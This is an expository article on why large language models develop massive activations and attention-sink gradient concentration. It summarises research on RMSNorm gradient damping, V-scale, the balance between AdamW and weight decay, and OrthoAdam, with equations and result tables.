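A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the network. Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer back to the first. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention passes gradients back in the same shares in which it passes values forward. If token t gives token s an attention share of aₜₛ, the head's output at t contains aₜₛvₛ, and so

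gradient at vₛ = Σ aₜₛ gₜ (over all tokens t from s onward)

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t.

Suppose each of 1,000 tokens gives the first token 60 percent of its attention. If every gₜ were the same vector, the first token's value vector would receive a gradient of 600 times that vector, while the other tokens' value vectors would receive 0.4 times it on average. If the gₜ had equal lengths but random directions, they would partly cancel, and the first token's value vector would receive a gradient about 19 times as long as a single gₜ.

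Chen, Lin and Yao call a token with such a concentration a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input with the average for the next 31 tokens. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained themselves and in four public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the query, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its query has no effect. The public models' gradients were computed on new text after training had finished, so they may differ from those during training.

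### Why a longer vector damps the gradient

On its way to earlier layers, the gradient passes through RMSNorm. Write y for the output of RMSNorm and r for rms(x). Changing the entry xⱼ changes output j directly and changes every output through r, whose derivative is xⱼ/(dr). Together these give

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = γᵢ ( δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(d r³) )

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, this is

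J = (1/r) · diag(γ) · ( I − xxᵀ/(d r²) )

If we neglect ε, the last bracket removes the part of a vector that lies along x and leaves the rest unchanged. This is scale invariance in another form, since a small change along x alters only its length. The bracket cannot lengthen a vector, and the gains can lengthen it by at most the largest of them, γ_max. Therefore

|gradient at x| ≤ (γ_max / rms(x)) · |gradient at y|

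The spike token in the earlier example, with entries of 2,000 and 1,000, had an rms of 34.9, while an ordinary token with entries of 0.2 throughout has an rms of 0.2. With gains of 1, a gradient of norm 1 at the output of RMSNorm has a norm of at most 0.029 at the input for the spike token and at most 5 for the ordinary one. If the spike token's output gradient is 40 times as large, its limit rises to 1.15, which is still below 5, so the spike more than compensates for the concentration of gradient on that token. Spikes of about 460 and 230 would be enough to make the limits equal.

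Chen, Lin and Yao observed this compensation in trained models. The attention sublayer greatly amplified the gradient at the first token, but RMSNorm then reduced it, so the total gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across the sublayer. They interpret massive activations as regulators of these gradients.

The bound proves that a large rms is enough to damp the gradient, but this interpretation also needs a reason for training to produce a large rms, since gradient descent reduces the loss and not the gradient. One possible reason is that the gradient RMSNorm passes back is at right angles to x, so a step against it makes x slightly longer, and a larger gradient lengthens it more. This would hold exactly only if training moved x directly, but training changes weights that all tokens share.

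### Damping the gradient by other means

If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, they should shrink when something else damps those gradients. To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao rescaled each value vector before attention averages it:

v̂ = v · |v|² / (|v|² + C)

The method, V-scale, learns C separately for each head, starting from the typical squared length of a value vector. It shrinks short vectors and the gradients that pass back through them, but hardly affects long ones. For example, if |v|² is a hundredth of C, V-scale multiplies the gradient by a factor between 0.01 and 0.03. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most.

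V-scale also changes the model's forward computation, so the researchers trained a control that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and V-scale's derivative in the backward pass. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from about 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained strong, but the norm of the first token's vector fell clearly, mainly because the MLPs wrote smaller outputs. The control had a similar effect. The researchers tested only the full version in a one-billion-parameter model, where it again preserved the sinks and reduced the norm. Perplexity on WikiText was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

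The paper shows the fall in norms mostly in plots, but a rounding test gives a sense of its size. The researchers stored activations in eight bits with one fixed range for all tokens, so huge values left little precision for ordinary ones. On a task of finding the right item among several in a long text, this reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 65.0 to 2.8 percent and the V-scale model's from 71.6 to 56.0 percent.

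The control has the same forward formula as the ordinary model, so it is good evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations. But it doesn't isolate the pressure on the residual stream, because the altered derivative also changes how the value matrix learns. The gradient account would also explain why models trained with learned keys have no massive activations. The gradients for such a key go to its own parameters instead of passing through a token's residual stream.

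### The largest entry and the rest of the vector

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed these activations through training. They trained a LayerNorm model with 51 million parameters and 512 dimensions on about 2 billion tokens. They also examined checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Activations in small models rarely meet the usual threshold for being massive, so the researchers tracked the largest entry at the sink token, in the layer where it most exceeded the median.

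The gradient bound depends on the rms of the whole vector, not on any single entry. To test this in the 51M model, McClendon and colleagues removed the largest entry by zeroing the weights that write to its dimension in every layer. The token's rms changed by only about 5 percent. If the gradient is proportional to 1/rms, its norm multiplied by the rms should stay constant. This product was 0.94 after they removed the largest entry and between 0.89 and 0.95 after they removed other large ones. They conclude that damping depends on the whole token's rms, and that the largest entry is one of several contributors to it.

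A change of 5 percent is too small to test the 1/rms relationship properly, because the product varied by about as much between removals. The largest entry's small contribution may also be specific to this model. A 5 percent drop in rms means the entry made up about 10 percent of the vector's squared length. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry makes up about 74 percent, and removing it would roughly halve the rms.

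Another experiment is better evidence that training responds to the vector's total length. McClendon and colleagues increased the vector's rms by the same amount in two ways, either by doubling the weights that write the largest entry or by scaling up the 16 largest entries together. Doubling the single entry changed the vector's direction 11 times as much, but after 300 more training steps, the excess rms had shrunk by similar amounts, 73 and 71 percent.

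### Different dimensions in every run

Massive activations occur in fixed dimensions of a trained model, but which dimensions depends on chance. In three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, the largest entries were in dimensions 357, 130 and 966 in one run; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. No dimension appeared in more than one run, which would happen about 97 percent of the time if each run's three dimensions were picked at random from the model's 1,024.

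The dimensions with the largest activations are set early in training. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest dimensions at the end of the default run were already the top three from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51M model, the largest entry moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 of 40,000. The top three dimensions were the same for ten unrelated texts.

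The other large dimensions then shrank. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of the Pythia run, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so their growth was more than a transfer from the other dimensions. The three dimensions partly duplicate one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered the average attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why these dimensions stayed large when others of similar size shrank.

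### Growth against weight decay

Most language models train with AdamW, which combines the Adam optimizer with weight decay. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

w → w − η ( g̃ + λw )

Here η is the learning rate, g̃ is the gradient after Adam's division and λ is the decay coefficient. Because of the division, a steady gradient of 0.001 changes a weight as fast as a steady gradient of 1.

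*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a simulation in which the norm of the sink token's vector kept growing under Adam, because Adam turned a shrinking gradient into nearly constant updates. The norm stayed small under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not divide the gradient by its recent magnitude. Replacing Adam with SGD also removed the sink token's large norm in a three-layer transformer trained on a simple task.

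McClendon and colleagues found a similar role for Adam in Pythia-410m. They estimated how fast the gradients enlarge the weights that write to the largest dimensions, relative to the weights' current size. The raw gradients gave a rate of about 0.0001, far too little to offset Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's division, the rate was above 0.01 for the large dimensions and near zero for random ones. These rates are estimates because the researchers approximated the division using gradients from a text collection other than the original training data.

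Their model of the peak balances this growth against decay. Let m be the size of the activation, and assume that it is proportional to the norm of the weights that write it. If the optimizer's push is c/m for some constant c, and decay pulls back with a strength of λm, growth stops when

c/m = λm, which gives m = √(c/λ)

The peak size is then proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the decay coefficient, so quadrupling λ halves the peak. In runs of the 51M model with decay coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4, the measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on the estimation method. Stronger decay also made the peak occur earlier. Without decay, no peak appeared during the observed training.

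McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match the exponent, so the form does not independently predict it. But the form also implies that m² should grow steadily while decay is still weak, and the norm of the writing weights did grow approximately as the square root of the number of steps.

To test whether decay stops the growth, the researchers continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay. At a constant learning rate, the median activation kept rising without decay and fell by 11 percent with it. The largest activation levelled off with decay instead of falling, so the causal evidence is clearer for the overall scale of activations than for the largest one.

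The balance does not explain why the largest entry later shrinks. In the 51M model, the norm of the weights that write this entry still rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the entry became smaller. The activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, for unknown reasons. The ratio of the largest entry to the median can hide the decline. In one layer, the ratio kept rising to about 400 after the largest entry had started to shrink, because the median shrank faster.

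### The same settings in 7B models

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7B pre-norm model one at a time. In the table, β₂ controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay (instead of 0.1) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
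| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| β₂ of 0.9 (instead of 0.95) | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, as expected from the balance model, but it also reduced the number of sinks and slightly worsened perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that further growth adds little once a spike dominates its vector.

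Doubling the number of training tokens halved the largest activation, while perplexity improved and sinks became more common. This resembles the late decline in the smaller models, but the paper compares only the final states of two runs, so it is unclear whether the activation had peaked earlier. The result fits poorly with the gradient account, in which more sinks should accumulate more gradient and therefore require larger activations. However, a better-trained model may have smaller gradients to begin with.

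### Why outliers occupy single dimensions

Little in the transformer's design favours large values in single dimensions. Once RMSNorm's gains are merged into the neighbouring weights, rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it leaves the model's function unchanged. A random rotation would spread the two massive activations of Llama 2 7B over all 4,096 dimensions, with entries of typical size 46.

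Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why trained models don't look like this. They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for normally distributed entries and higher when a few entries are extreme. In their 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

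They then tested possible causes. Kurtosis stayed high when they replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all dimensions, so LayerNorm was not responsible. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss. This suggests that limited numerical precision, which could favour keeping large and small values in separate dimensions, was not responsible either.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sublayers. When all sublayers shared the same rotation, kurtosis was about 3 in the stream but remained high in the rotated vectors that the sublayers received. When each sublayer had its own rotation, only weak outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. The outliers therefore align with the coordinates in which the sublayers store their weights, which are also the coordinates in which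 Adam rescales the gradient. They considered Adam the likely cause but did not try another optimizer.

Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. Its first step has nearly the same size for every entry, so a gradient of (10, 0.1) gives a step in the direction of (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (7.14, −7.0) and the step (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD takes the same step in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that when recovering a matrix from measurements, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but changed that of gradient descent only by rounding error.

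*From Attention to Activation* tested several optimizers, including a new one called OrthoAdam, on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam and rotates the resulting step back. All models in the first five rows use softmax-off-by-one and an RMSNorm with a single gain.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
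|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (divides gradients as Adam does, without averaging them) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per dimension | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam's division aligns outliers with dimensions. It is not the only cause, though, because in the last two rows outliers returned with ordinary softmax or separate gains even under OrthoAdam.

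In longer runs with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first. Changing the optimizer removed most of the outlier dimensions in this GPT-2 model, but not the massive activations at its attention sink. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam made almost no difference unless softmax changed too.

Low kurtosis also doesn't prove that a large component has gone. Kurtosis measures how closely a vector aligns with individual dimensions, regardless of its length, so a long vector whose entries are all of similar size can have a kurtosis of 3. OrthoAdam may therefore partly spread large components over many dimensions instead of removing them.

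### What the size encodes

The size of massive activations depends far more on training settings than on the input. Across the 7B runs, the largest activation ranges from 1,447 to 12,275, a factor of more than eight. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percent across 100 texts. Two of the 7B runs both had a perplexity of 10.1, but their largest activations were 2,832 and 3,818.

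Adam and weight decay set the general scale of a dimension, but a model could still store information in variations around that scale. Entropy neurons do this when they adjust the model's confidence from one token to the next. The evidence on optimization therefore weakens the case that massive activations are stored values, but models could still use magnitude to store information in other dimensions.

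The most detailed experiments also come from small models with little training. Judging from its weight norms, the 51M model's largest entry fell from about 45 to 37 during the decline. This is well below the usual threshold of 100, and many other entries were nearly as large. McClendon and colleagues caution that their comparisons between entries of similar size may not carry over to fully trained models, where a few entries are much larger than the rest. The V-scale experiments stop at a billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. The 7B study reports one run per setting and tests only two values of weight decay. Testing the λ^(−1/2) relationship at that scale would require several non-zero weight decay values and checkpoints from throughout each run.
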